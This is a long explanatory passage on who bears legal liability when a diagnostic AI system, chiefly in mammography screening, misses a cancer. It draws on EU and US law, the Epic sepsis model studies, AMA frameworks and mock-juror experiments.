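These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Most of the Act was due to take effect in August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

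In the United States, the phrase "independently review" comes from a law that determines which software the FDA regulates as a medical device. The law exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance, reissued in January 2026, explains what the developer should provide to make this review possible, such as a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the evidence that it works.

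This test is for software and imposes no duty on the physician. A program that fails it can still reach the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Programs that analyse medical images automatically fail a different condition, so this test doesn't determine whether a mammography system is a device. Where the test does apply, reviewing the basis of a recommendation takes much less work than repeating the diagnosis. A physician can see which guideline and laboratory values led a program to suggest a diagnosis, and judge whether they fit her patient.

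None of these rules requires independent re-reading. Where a second human reading is compulsory, the requirement usually comes from a medical programme's own rules, such as the German guideline that two radiologists must read every screening mammogram. Those rules predate current machine-learning systems, and the bodies that wrote them can change them when the evidence is good enough.

### Claims so far and the older cases

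Courts have given little direct guidance on diagnostic AI. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) described the American case law on physicians' use of it as undeveloped. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article saying that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Such claims do not establish that AI caused the harm. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has received referrals about misuse of AI.

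American malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC (2026), and older cases suggest blaming the tool will not help them much. Maliha and colleagues found that courts have let claims proceed against practitioners who relied on an intake form that did not collect a complete history. Courts have been reluctant to reduce a physician's liability when a drug company gave inadequate warnings, and many do not excuse malpractice because a technician or manufacturer made a mistake. Most courts also refuse to treat clinical guidelines as conclusive proof of the standard of care, so an endorsement like the one Berz relies on may protect an American physician less than an English one.

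The intake form is the closest of these to a diagnostic system, since someone else designed it and the practitioner trusted it. But the practitioner could have read the form and noticed the missing question, while a physician who receives an all-clear from a neural network has no comparable way to see what it missed. A court that ignored this difference would make the physician a "liability sink", a person who bears the legal liability for the system's errors.

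By analogy with aviation law, a physician could face a claim either for trusting the machine or for overriding it. In 1949, an American court held that the crew of a plane on autopilot had an unavoidable duty to keep a constant lookout. Froomkin and colleagues cite later commentary that a court may infer negligence if a pilot switches to manual control in a crisis. The duty to keep a lookout is easier to justify for pilots, though, because a pilot who looks out of the window can recognise another plane at once.

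Patients who sue over medical software also have to show how it caused their injury. One court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient could not show how the robot's error messages and failure had harmed him. Another court upheld a jury's award against a developer whose software had kept a catheter burning heart tissue. Maliha and colleagues think this uncertainty leads injured patients to sue physicians and hospitals instead of developers.

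## What manufacturers, programmers and hospitals answer for

Injured patients tend to sue their physician or hospital, but other people may have caused the missed cancer. Verdicchio and Perin describe how each contributor to a brain-scan program could make it miss a malformation. The table adapts their list to a mammogram, with example faults, and adds the hospital that bought, configured and monitored the system.

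| Contributor | Possible fault | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner maker | A failing detector blurs the area with the tumour | Calibration records, fault logs | Hospital, scanner maker |
| Image-processing supplier | Noise removal erases tiny specks of calcium | The raw image beside the processed one | Hospital, if it kept the raw file |
| Suppliers of reference and training data | Too few women with dense breasts, or cancers labelled "normal" | Data records and labels | Data suppliers, manufacturer |
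| Designers | The network shrinks images so much that small tumours disappear | Design documents, test results by tumour size | Manufacturer |
| Programmers | A bug makes the system skip one of the four X-ray views | Source code, bug reports | Manufacturer |
| Hospital | Staff raise the threshold to reduce recalls | Settings log, monitoring reports | Hospital |
| Clinician | She ignores a lump recorded in the patient's notes | Medical record, log of which images she opened | Hospital |

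The patient can usually get her own medical record, but the companies and the hospital hold nearly all the other evidence, and some of it may no longer exist. Hospitals often keep only the processed version of a mammogram, which makes a fault in the processing software hard to prove years later.

### Which fault made the difference

Software does make it easier to prove why a cancer was missed. A stored version of a diagnostic system normally gives the same result whenever it processes the same file, whereas a radiologist cannot reread an image exactly as she would have three years ago. An expert can therefore change one thing at a time and see whether the system would have flagged the cancer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the image scored 38 and the hospital had raised the threshold from 35 to 40. The system flags the image at the old threshold, so it missed the cancer because of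 the hospital's change.

Sometimes correcting either of two faults would have led the system to flag the image. If a network trained on more women with dense breasts would have given the image a score of 45, better training data would also have produced a flag, and a court could hold both the hospital and the manufacturer liable. The patient's case is harder if a blurred image and a poorly trained network would each have been enough to hide the tumour. Each defendant can then argue that the system would have missed the cancer even without its own fault.

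Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge that errors can accumulate like this, and that it would be very difficult to prove how each person's conduct contributed to the harm. Even a correct flag doesn't guarantee a diagnosis, since British reading panels overruled many of them. The patient would have to show that a flag would probably have led to treatment in time.

Two versions of the case help compare the rules that follow. In the raised-threshold version, the hospital raised the threshold to reduce recalls without finding out how many more cancers the system would miss. In the faultless version, everyone did their work properly, and the system missed the cancer because no system finds every cancer.

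### Product liability in Europe

A patient who sues a manufacturer for negligence has to show that it was careless. Under European product liability rules dating from 1985, however, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if it was careful. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm.

The 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether software that a hospital downloads or uses over the internet counted as a product. It was also unclear whether wrong information could make a product defective. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not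 make the newspaper a defective product. The manufacturer of a diagnostic system could have argued that a wrong all-clear was also just bad information and did not make the system defective.

Directive 2024/2853 covers software, whether a hospital installs it or uses it online. Companies that build AI into medical devices count as manufacturers under the directive (Cognizant, *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?*, 2026). EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A hospital can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a system. Retraining the network might qualify, but moving the threshold within the manufacturer's permitted range probably would not.

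Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability it has to keep learning. If its purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so, as when a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire.

The patient's lawyer will compare the mammography system to the smoke alarm. The manufacturer will reply that nobody is entitled to expect a screening test to find every cancer, particularly if the instructions state how many it misses. In the faultless version, the manufacturer seems to have the better argument, since the system did what its documentation promised. Under the directive, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, but a missed cancer doesn't prove that the system was defective.

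In 2015 the EU Court of Justice ruled that if a series of pacemakers has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court can treat every pacemaker in the series as defective without finding a fault in the individual device. By the same reasoning, if a diagnostic system misses far more cancers in women with dense breasts than its documentation discloses, a woman in that group might be able to prove a defect from the group's results, without explaining why the system cleared her image.

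Under the directive, the court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, but the patient must still show that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

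These rules would help a patient who suspects that the training data was poor but cannot see it. They are less useful in the raised-threshold version, because a system can be sound when it leaves the manufacturer and still miss cancers because of the hospital's settings. The manufacturer might still be liable if it let hospitals choose a dangerous threshold without warning them. The hospital's mistake would not then reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer could ask the hospital to contribute.

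The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure and presume a link between a defendant's fault and a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for its choice of threshold therefore depends on national negligence law. Britain has not adopted the new product directive, and its Consumer Protection Act of 1987 still covers "goods or electricity", so it is uncertain whether the Act applies to software.

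### Product liability in the United States

American courts have also been unsure whether software is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating poisonous mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. Courts still disagree, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, thinks courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

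Even if a court treats the system as a product, the patient often has to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have designed it better. For an opaque network, that may require an expert to build or find an alternative that would have flagged her cancer. The easiest alternative to describe is the same system with a lower threshold, but more healthy women would also have been recalled, and the manufacturer can argue that this makes the alternative a worse design.

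Another obstacle is the learned intermediary rule. Manufacturers of drugs and medical devices must warn of their products' risks, but in most states they can do so by warning the physician, who is supposed to weigh the risks for each patient. A manufacturer that tells radiologists what share of cancers its system misses may have met this duty even if no patient hears the figure.

The rule assumes that a physician can use the warning to decide about an individual patient, but a radiologist can't tell from an overall miss rate which all-clears to doubt. If no radiologist sees the image, there is no intermediary at all. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that a polio vaccine manufacturer could not rely on physicians to pass on its warning, because people received the vaccine at mass clinics where no physician assessed them individually. An autonomous screening system resembles those clinics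 more than an ordinary prescription.

Manufacturers also use contracts to assign the decision to physicians. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable, because the software's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The patient never agreed to that clause and probably never saw it. The ruling gives manufacturers a strong reason to include such a clause, even when they advertise the system as a way to save doctors' time.

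Federal approval can also block some claims. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, patients often cannot sue under state law over the design of a device that passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most diagnostic software reached the market through a less demanding process, which usually leaves patients free to bring such claims. A manufacturer that undergoes stricter testing may therefore get more protection from lawsuits, which is reasonable only if the testing is good enough to replace them.

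### Individual programmers

Patients rarely sue individual programmers, because the company that employs them is usually liable for their mistakes and has far more money and insurance. A programmer has a contract with the company but no direct relationship with the patient. It is also hard to show that one person was negligent when dozens have changed the same code and the company decided how much testing to do.

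The accidents with the Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation, had several causes. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One programmer, whose name the public never learned, had written most of the software. Some of the overdoses happened when an operator corrected an entry so quickly that the software set the machine up wrongly. But the manufacturer had also removed the mechanical safety devices that protected patients in earlier models, and it had tested the software poorly. Patients and their families sued the companies and hospitals, and the lawsuits ended in settlements.

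Programmers still have professional duties. The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing professionals, expects members under its code of ethics to evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly, take extraordinary care with machine learning, and report signs that a system might cause harm. A programmer who notices that the network does badly on dense breasts should tell her managers and make sure the documentation mentions it. If they refuse, she may have to go to a regulator.

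A programmer can deserve blame for staying silent about a problem even though no court will order her to pay. But a programmer who wrote an ordinary bug that a reckless company's testing missed may deserve little blame, even if the bug caused serious harm. Holding the company liable gives it a reason to employ enough testers and listen to their warnings, which an individual programmer often cannot arrange.

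### The hospital's liability

Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence, a rule called vicarious liability. In England, a patient who sues over a radiologist's mistake in an NHS hospital normally claims against the hospital's trust, and NHS Resolution pays on the trust's behalf. The radiologist doesn't pay, though she may have to answer to her employer or the General Medical Council. Many American radiologists are independent contractors, but a court may still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed that the radiologist worked for the hospital.

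A hospital also has duties of its own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that hospitals must keep their equipment safe, select competent physicians, oversee those who treat patients, and adopt adequate rules. A diagnostic system is equipment, but the hospital also relies on it to do a physician's work, so it would be odd to check a new radiologist's record but not the system's.

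A hospital can also be negligent in how it organizes its staff. In *Bull v Devon*, the English Court of Appeal held a health authority liable because its arrangements had failed to bring an obstetrician quickly enough to a mother giving birth to twins. The claimant did not have to show that an individual doctor had been careless. A hospital that requires a radiologist to approve an all-clear every ten seconds could face a similar claim, because the fault is in the arrangement and she cannot correct it by trying harder.

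If the hospital raised the threshold in the missed-cancer case, it is the obvious defendant, because it chose the setting, holds the log, and could have tested the new threshold on old mammograms. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that under new California laws, hospitals and clinics as well as developers will answer for how AI behaves in clinical care.

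According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, because flaws in such opaque systems are hard to identify. AdvaMed, the American trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. A manufacturer can compare results from many hospitals but may never learn which patients later developed cancer. A hospital can find that out for its own patients but may have too few to detect a problem. Good monitoring therefore needs both the manufacturer and the hospital, and their contract should specify who collects the outcome data and who must act on it.

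### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, built a model that monitors those records and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Because hospitals used the model as decision-support software, the FDA had not cleared it, and only the hospitals supervised its use, according to Cognizant.

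Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). When they compared a patient with sepsis to one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. At the threshold they tested, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

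The model was also supposed to find patients whom clinicians had overlooked. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about 7% of all those with sepsis. A clinician who saw a single alert could not have worked out any of this, but the hospital could, because it had thousands of old records and knew which patients had developed sepsis.

Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. The objection partly supports holding hospitals responsible, since a hospital that skips necessary tuning has used the product badly. But if tuning is necessary, the accuracy figures in a sales document may not apply until the hospital has done it, and the manufacturer should make that clear. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data.

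A second Michigan study suggests why the accuracy figures can vary so much. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when its predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before the first order for a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect a serious infection, so the model was often detecting signs that a doctor was already worried. A hospital has to test whether a system helps at the moment someone would use it, as well as whether its scores match the final diagnoses.

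Local testing can also have good results. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter on the use of AI in academic medical centres, reports the Cleveland Clinic's figures for a different sepsis system, which it used in more than 760,000 patient encounters. The system identified 46% more cases than older tools and produced a tenth as many false alerts. The clinic tested it carefully before using it and continued to monitor it. Although these figures are the clinic's own, they make it harder for a large hospital to claim that such testing is impossible.

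For mammography, the same kind of test takes much longer, because missed cancers are found so late. To measure a sensitivity of about 54% to within ten percentage points, a hospital would need about 95 cancers. At the cancer rate in the British test, it would have to include about 5,500 women and follow them for 39 months. A large screening service can reach these numbers by using old images, but a small hospital would have to pool its results with others. A court could reasonably expect the small hospital to do so, or to find out whether a similar hospital had already tested the system.

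### Sharing liability according to control

Few governments have decided how to divide liability among these parties. The World Health Organization's European office surveyed 50 of the region's 53 countries for *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2025), and fewer than one in ten had liability standards for AI in health care. Officials in 86% of the countries named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adopting it. Patients in countries without liability standards for AI can still sue under ordinary negligence and product liability laws, but they and the defendants have little idea who will have to pay.

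The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, wants liability to depend on control. Its non-binding governance framework of 13 October 2026 covers AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

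On 29 October the AMA followed this with a liability framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. In the AMA's view, doctors should not have to stand between the system and the patient when they don't control how others develop and deploy it, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, had made the same case to TechNation, saying that the developer, vendor, implementer or buyer can often reduce a risk better than the physician can.

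The principle works well for the raised-threshold version. The hospital controlled the setting and could have discovered its effect, so it pays and has a reason to test the next change. The physician would answer only for what she could have noticed. The principle is less helpful in the faultless version, because the people with the most control used it properly, and the patient gets no compensation unless the manufacturer is liable without fault.

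In November the AMA's House of Delegates called for state and federal laws that shield physicians when a system used as intended injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors that make physicians use a particular system would be responsible for harmful errors that result. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA also wants to protect physicians who decline to use a system or follow its recommendation.

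If the law protected a physician whether she followed the system or overrode it, she would no longer accept false alarms or reject correct all-clears just to avoid a lawsuit, and could go by the evidence. But blanket protection would also cover a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag without opening the image. A better rule would protect a physician's choice between her own judgement and the system's, provided that she reached her judgement with reasonable care.

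The AMA represents physicians, and its proposals move liability away from them. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American physicians, is stricter. Ehrenfeld told Law360 that under the federation's principles, the physician would be solely liable for harm from these tools, whereas the AMA favours shared liability. Under the federation's rule, patients would always know whom to sue, but manufacturers and hospitals would have less reason to prevent errors that the physician cannot see.

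The AMA's position is also hard to reconcile with its own policy on autonomy. At its June 2026 annual meeting, it adopted the principle that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. If physicians insist on overseeing every diagnosis, hospitals can fairly ask what those physicians will answer for. The AMA can reply that a physician should answer for her own reading and not for the network's design, which is convincing when she has time to make a reading.

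In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors and pays claims against them, has supported a different approach. *Avoiding the AI "Off-Switch"* (2025), a white paper funded by its research foundation, recommends that AI tools give clinicians information rather than recommendations until product liability law covers the tools properly. In the missed-cancer case, the system could mark suspicious areas but could not classify the image as normal. This would reduce the risk that the physician takes the blame for a machine's judgement. It would also remove most of the time saving, and the physician would still be liable for any cancer that she and the system both missed.

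### Sharing liability without finding the fault

Under common-enterprise liability, a court would treat the companies that jointly built and supplied the machine as one enterprise, with each liable for the whole harm. The patient could collect from any of them without having to work out which was at fault, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed this approach for self-driving cars in *Machines Without Principals* (2014).

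This would help her most when the image was blurred and the network was poorly trained, and either problem alone would have hidden the tumour. If the rule applied whenever the system missed a cancer, she would also be compensated in the version where nobody was at fault. The rule would cover the version with the raised threshold if the hospital were added to the enterprise, although Vladeck's proposal was about manufacturers.

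Sharing the cost of a claim weakens each member's reason to prevent the harm. For example, if five members share a $500,000 claim equally, a member that could have prevented it by spending $150,000 would have saved only its $100,000 share. If all five split the cost of the precaution, each spends $30,000 and saves $100,000. The members therefore need a contract that finances such precautions, but a small supplier of training data may have little say in its terms.

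No-fault funds compensate people without determining who caused the harm. New Zealand already covers many treatment injuries this way. The United States pays people injured by vaccines from a fund financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A similar levy on each mammogram could compensate women whose cancers a system missed.

The fund would have to decide which missed cancers qualify for payment. If it paid £100,000 (again an invented figure) to each of the 919 women in the British test whom the system cleared and who turned out to have cancer, the levy would have to be about £790 for every woman screened. Many of those cancers may not have been visible on the image, or the delay may not have made them more harmful. If only one in ten qualified, the levy would fall to about £79, but experts would then have to identify the cancers that a competent reader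 would have seen, which is part of the dispute the fund was supposed to avoid.

It would also be strange to compensate a woman whose cancer a machine missed but not one whose radiologist missed a similar cancer without being negligent. A fund for all screening errors would be fairer and more expensive. Under a flat levy, a careless manufacturer would pay no more per mammogram than a careful one. The fund could charge more for systems with worse results, but it would have to adjust for each hospital's mix of patients, because more cancers are missed in high-risk groups.

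### Manufacturers that accept liability

A manufacturer can also promise to pay for misdiagnoses. The maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous system for diabetic eye disease, has said that it carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnoses if clinics use it as intended. The family doctor whose staff take the photographs then doesn't have to answer for a diagnosis she isn't qualified to make.

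This gives the manufacturer a strong reason to improve the system, because it pays for the errors and can change the design. The clinic still has to take good photographs and choose suitable patients. If a similar promise covered the missed mammogram, the manufacturer would probably refuse to pay in the raised-threshold version, because the hospital had changed the setting. In the faultless version, a promise to pay malpractice claims would help the patient only if she had a valid claim, while a promise to pay for every wrong all-clear would cover her even without one.

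Companies can more easily afford to promise payment for missed diagnoses of a slow disease, such as diabetic eye disease, than of breast cancer. A mammography company that made this promise would have to set its prices to cover thousands of misses, so its reluctance to do so would not prove that its system was worse than a radiologist.

Doctronic, an American company, has bought malpractice insurance for a system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Politico reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone. Renewing a prescription for a known condition is easier than diagnosing a new one, so the arrangement is only a limited precedent for mammography. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, sees the arrangement as a sign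 that technology companies may accept shared liability. Anderson said Utah was considering shared liability too.

Insurance provides money to pay a claim, but it doesn't determine who is liable. It can still improve safety if the insurer examines the system and charges more for a risky one, but the insurer has few past claims from which to estimate the risk of a new kind of system. Some physicians object to the arrangement altogether. In a resolution submitted for the AMA's 2026 annual meeting, delegates cited Doctronic and asked for model legislation to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing (AMA (2026)).

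### Contracts and insurance exclusions

Most companies make no such promise. Anderson told Newsweek's summit that hospitals and the leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and take responsibility for them. For now, Anderson said, the health system is responsible when something goes wrong. Contracts often reinforce this through an indemnity clause, in which one party agrees to reimburse the other's losses. If a patient wins a claim against a manufacturer that the hospital has indemnified, the hospital may have to pay.

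Vendors' "hold harmless" clauses are older than machine-learning diagnosis. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) criticised vendors of medical record software for using contracts to pass liability to hospitals and clinicians, even for software faults the vendors knew about. The AMA's October framework targets indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

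The new EU directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to escape its liability to the patient, but companies and hospitals can still agree on who bears the final cost. Under an indemnity clause, the manufacturer would compensate the patient and recover the money from the hospital. The manufacturer would then have less reason to correct the network, which could undo much of the directive's effect on safety.

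An indemnity makes more sense when each party covers the errors it can control. The manufacturer could cover errors from the design, training data and updates, and the hospital could cover errors from its settings, image quality and staffing. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* suggests that hospitals assess a system by how likely it is to err, how easily someone could catch the error, how much harm it would do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. Errors in an autonomous mammogram reading are hard to catch and can do serious harm, so a hospital should want much better terms for it than for software that outlines a heart chamber.

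Insurers may limit what the hospital or physician can recover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. These are for general business policies and concern systems that produce text or images, so they would not normally affect a neural network that reads mammograms. A hospital that uses a language model to draft reports might have to check its cover more carefully.

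Malpractice insurance usually covers the professional services of the people it insures. If software clears a mammogram that no physician sees, the insurer may argue that no insured person provided a service. It could also explicitly exclude unreviewed diagnoses. The hospital would then need separate cover, or a promise from the manufacturer to pay claims, before it stopped human review. Otherwise, it might keep a radiologist approving all-clears to preserve its insurance, even if she had no time to look at the images.

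## Whom jurors, patients and physicians hold responsible

Insurers and hospitals have to guess how a court would treat a physician who relied on a diagnostic system, because few cases have reached a verdict. Most American malpractice claims settle out of court, and the rest take years. Researchers have therefore invented cases and asked members of the public to judge them as jurors would. Other researchers have asked patients and physicians who should be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

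### Mock jurors on following a system's advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer borrowed a case that Price, Gerke and Cohen had invented for their legal analysis. A woman has ovarian cancer, and an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. Her physician accepts or rejects the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harms her. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning less liability.

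The researchers ran the experiment in March 2020 with American adults. They excluded a third of those who finished it for failing questions about what had happened in the story, which left 1,356. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated it in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the treatment met the standard of care.

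| Recommended dose and physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, an obvious misprint. Its other figures imply about 6.07.)

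All four groups of mock jurors judged a physician more harshly for rejecting a recommended standard dose than for accepting it. On Price and colleagues' reading of the law, a physician who receives unusual advice is safest if she rejects it and gives standard care. But the 2020 jurors slightly preferred the physician who accepted the unusual dose, and in the later groups the difference could be due to chance. These results give a physician a legal reason to follow the system when it recommends standard care, but no clear reason to reject it when it recommends unusual care.

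Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. American surveys suggest the opposite, since the penalty for rejecting standard advice was 1.9 points in 2020 and 0.7 in 2023. The 2023 survey worded its question differently, so Americans may not have changed their minds, but relying on the 1.9-point figure would be unwise.

### Missing what the system found

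Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They held her more culpable if AI had detected it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study with Grayson Baird, said this could leave her worse off than if she had missed it without using AI.

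It can be reasonable to blame someone more for an error made after a warning, but how much more depends on how often the warnings are false, which a juror may not know. The researchers told some participants the system's false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are false, and its false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. According to 2 Minute Medicine, participants given these rates sided with the patient less often.

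In the British mammography test, the false discovery rate was 86% and the false omission rate was 0.8%. A juror who hears only that the software marked the tumour may assume its marks are usually right. If she learns that about six out of seven are false, she can see why a careful radiologist might have dismissed this one. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein suggests a possible explanation for the result, which is that people have "magical thinking about AI" and believe it is more accurate than it is.

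The experiment gives radiologists a reason to accept flags they believe to be false. Patients would then undergo unnecessary scans and biopsies to protect the radiologist. It also gives hospitals a reason to measure a system's error rates on their own patients and keep the results, so that a defence lawyer can cite them. An error rate should protect a radiologist only if she examined the marked spot before dismissing the flag, however many other flags were false.

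Hospitals also have a less welcome incentive to delete the AI's flags. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. Deleting them leaves the patient's lawyer with less to show the jury, though an English court could hold the deletion against a hospital that had a duty to keep them.

### Reading the scan once or twice

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues then tested whether the verdict depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which 282 mock jurors read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage. AI had flagged his CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. In one version, she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it both before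 and after seeing the AI result.

Nearly 75% of the mock jurors found that the physician had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53%, still a majority, when she read it twice. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error puts the difference between about 11 and 33 percentage points, so the second reading probably did make jurors less likely to find against her.

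The second reading did not help this patient. The mock jurors presumably took it as a sign of care, which is reasonable to consider in a negligence case. But the experiment can't show that reading twice catches more bleeds. Radiologists who answer first may stick to their answer, as those in the veterinary experiment did. A hospital could introduce double reading to protect itself from liability without knowing whether it helps patients.

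Bernstein told AJMC that reading twice takes longer but lowers liability, and that each practice must weigh the two for itself. Reading twice looks better to jurors, but it takes at least as long as reading without the system, so a hospital that bought the system to save time would save none.

### From mock verdicts to real ones

Real jurors hear experts from both sides, see the scan and argue with one another before they decide. The written stories used in the experiments leave all this out, and the missing scan may matter most. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. A stored software flag would point out the abnormality in the same way, so the experiments may underestimate how much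 it hurts the radiologist. However, a good expert witness could also explain false flags better than a sentence of statistics does.

The stories also leave out one of the patient's main difficulties, proving that the physician's decision caused the harm. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that it undoubtedly had, but a patient with a missed cancer often can't prove this. A rating of 3.87 out of 7 also doesn't translate directly into a verdict. In England, judges decide nearly all medical negligence claims without a jury, so the American results are a poor guide to what would happen there.

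A physician made the final decision in all these experiments, so none of them shows whom jurors would blame for a cancer missed in an image that no radiologist had read. Jurors might blame the hospital or the manufacturer, or they might judge everyone more harshly because nobody had looked at the image.

### What patients ask for

For *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, Karger (2026) held seven focus groups with 34 patients in western Germany in 2022 and 2023. She asked them to imagine that their doctor suspected multiple sclerosis and wanted an MRI scan. All but three would choose a radiology practice that used AI, as long as physicians interpreted the findings and made the final diagnosis. Only one was content to leave the diagnosis to AI.

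Many of the patients wanted the physician to evaluate the images independently and form her own opinion, not just check whether the AI's finding was plausible. If she disagreed with the AI, most would seek a third opinion, usually from another physician. The patients seem to have arrived on their own at something close to Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement.

They also doubted they would get the checking they asked for. They expected radiologists to trust the system too much, lose skill and approve results more quickly. One participant predicted that each physician in the chain would assume the previous one had looked properly. Some wanted the system to be clearly more accurate than a physician, and one suggested 99%. Another asked why people set much higher standards for machines than for themselves, and admitted having no answer.

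Most of the patients were highly educated, and many had volunteered through patient organisations. Such a sample can reveal patients' reasons but not how common they are. Karger cites two surveys that asked about diagnosis without a physician. In a 2025 survey on mammography by Ozcan and colleagues, 4% of patients accepted AI alone reading the images, while 71% preferred it as a second opinion. In a 2020 survey on skin cancer by Jutzi and colleagues, 41% favoured AI alone and 94% favoured it as support for the physician.

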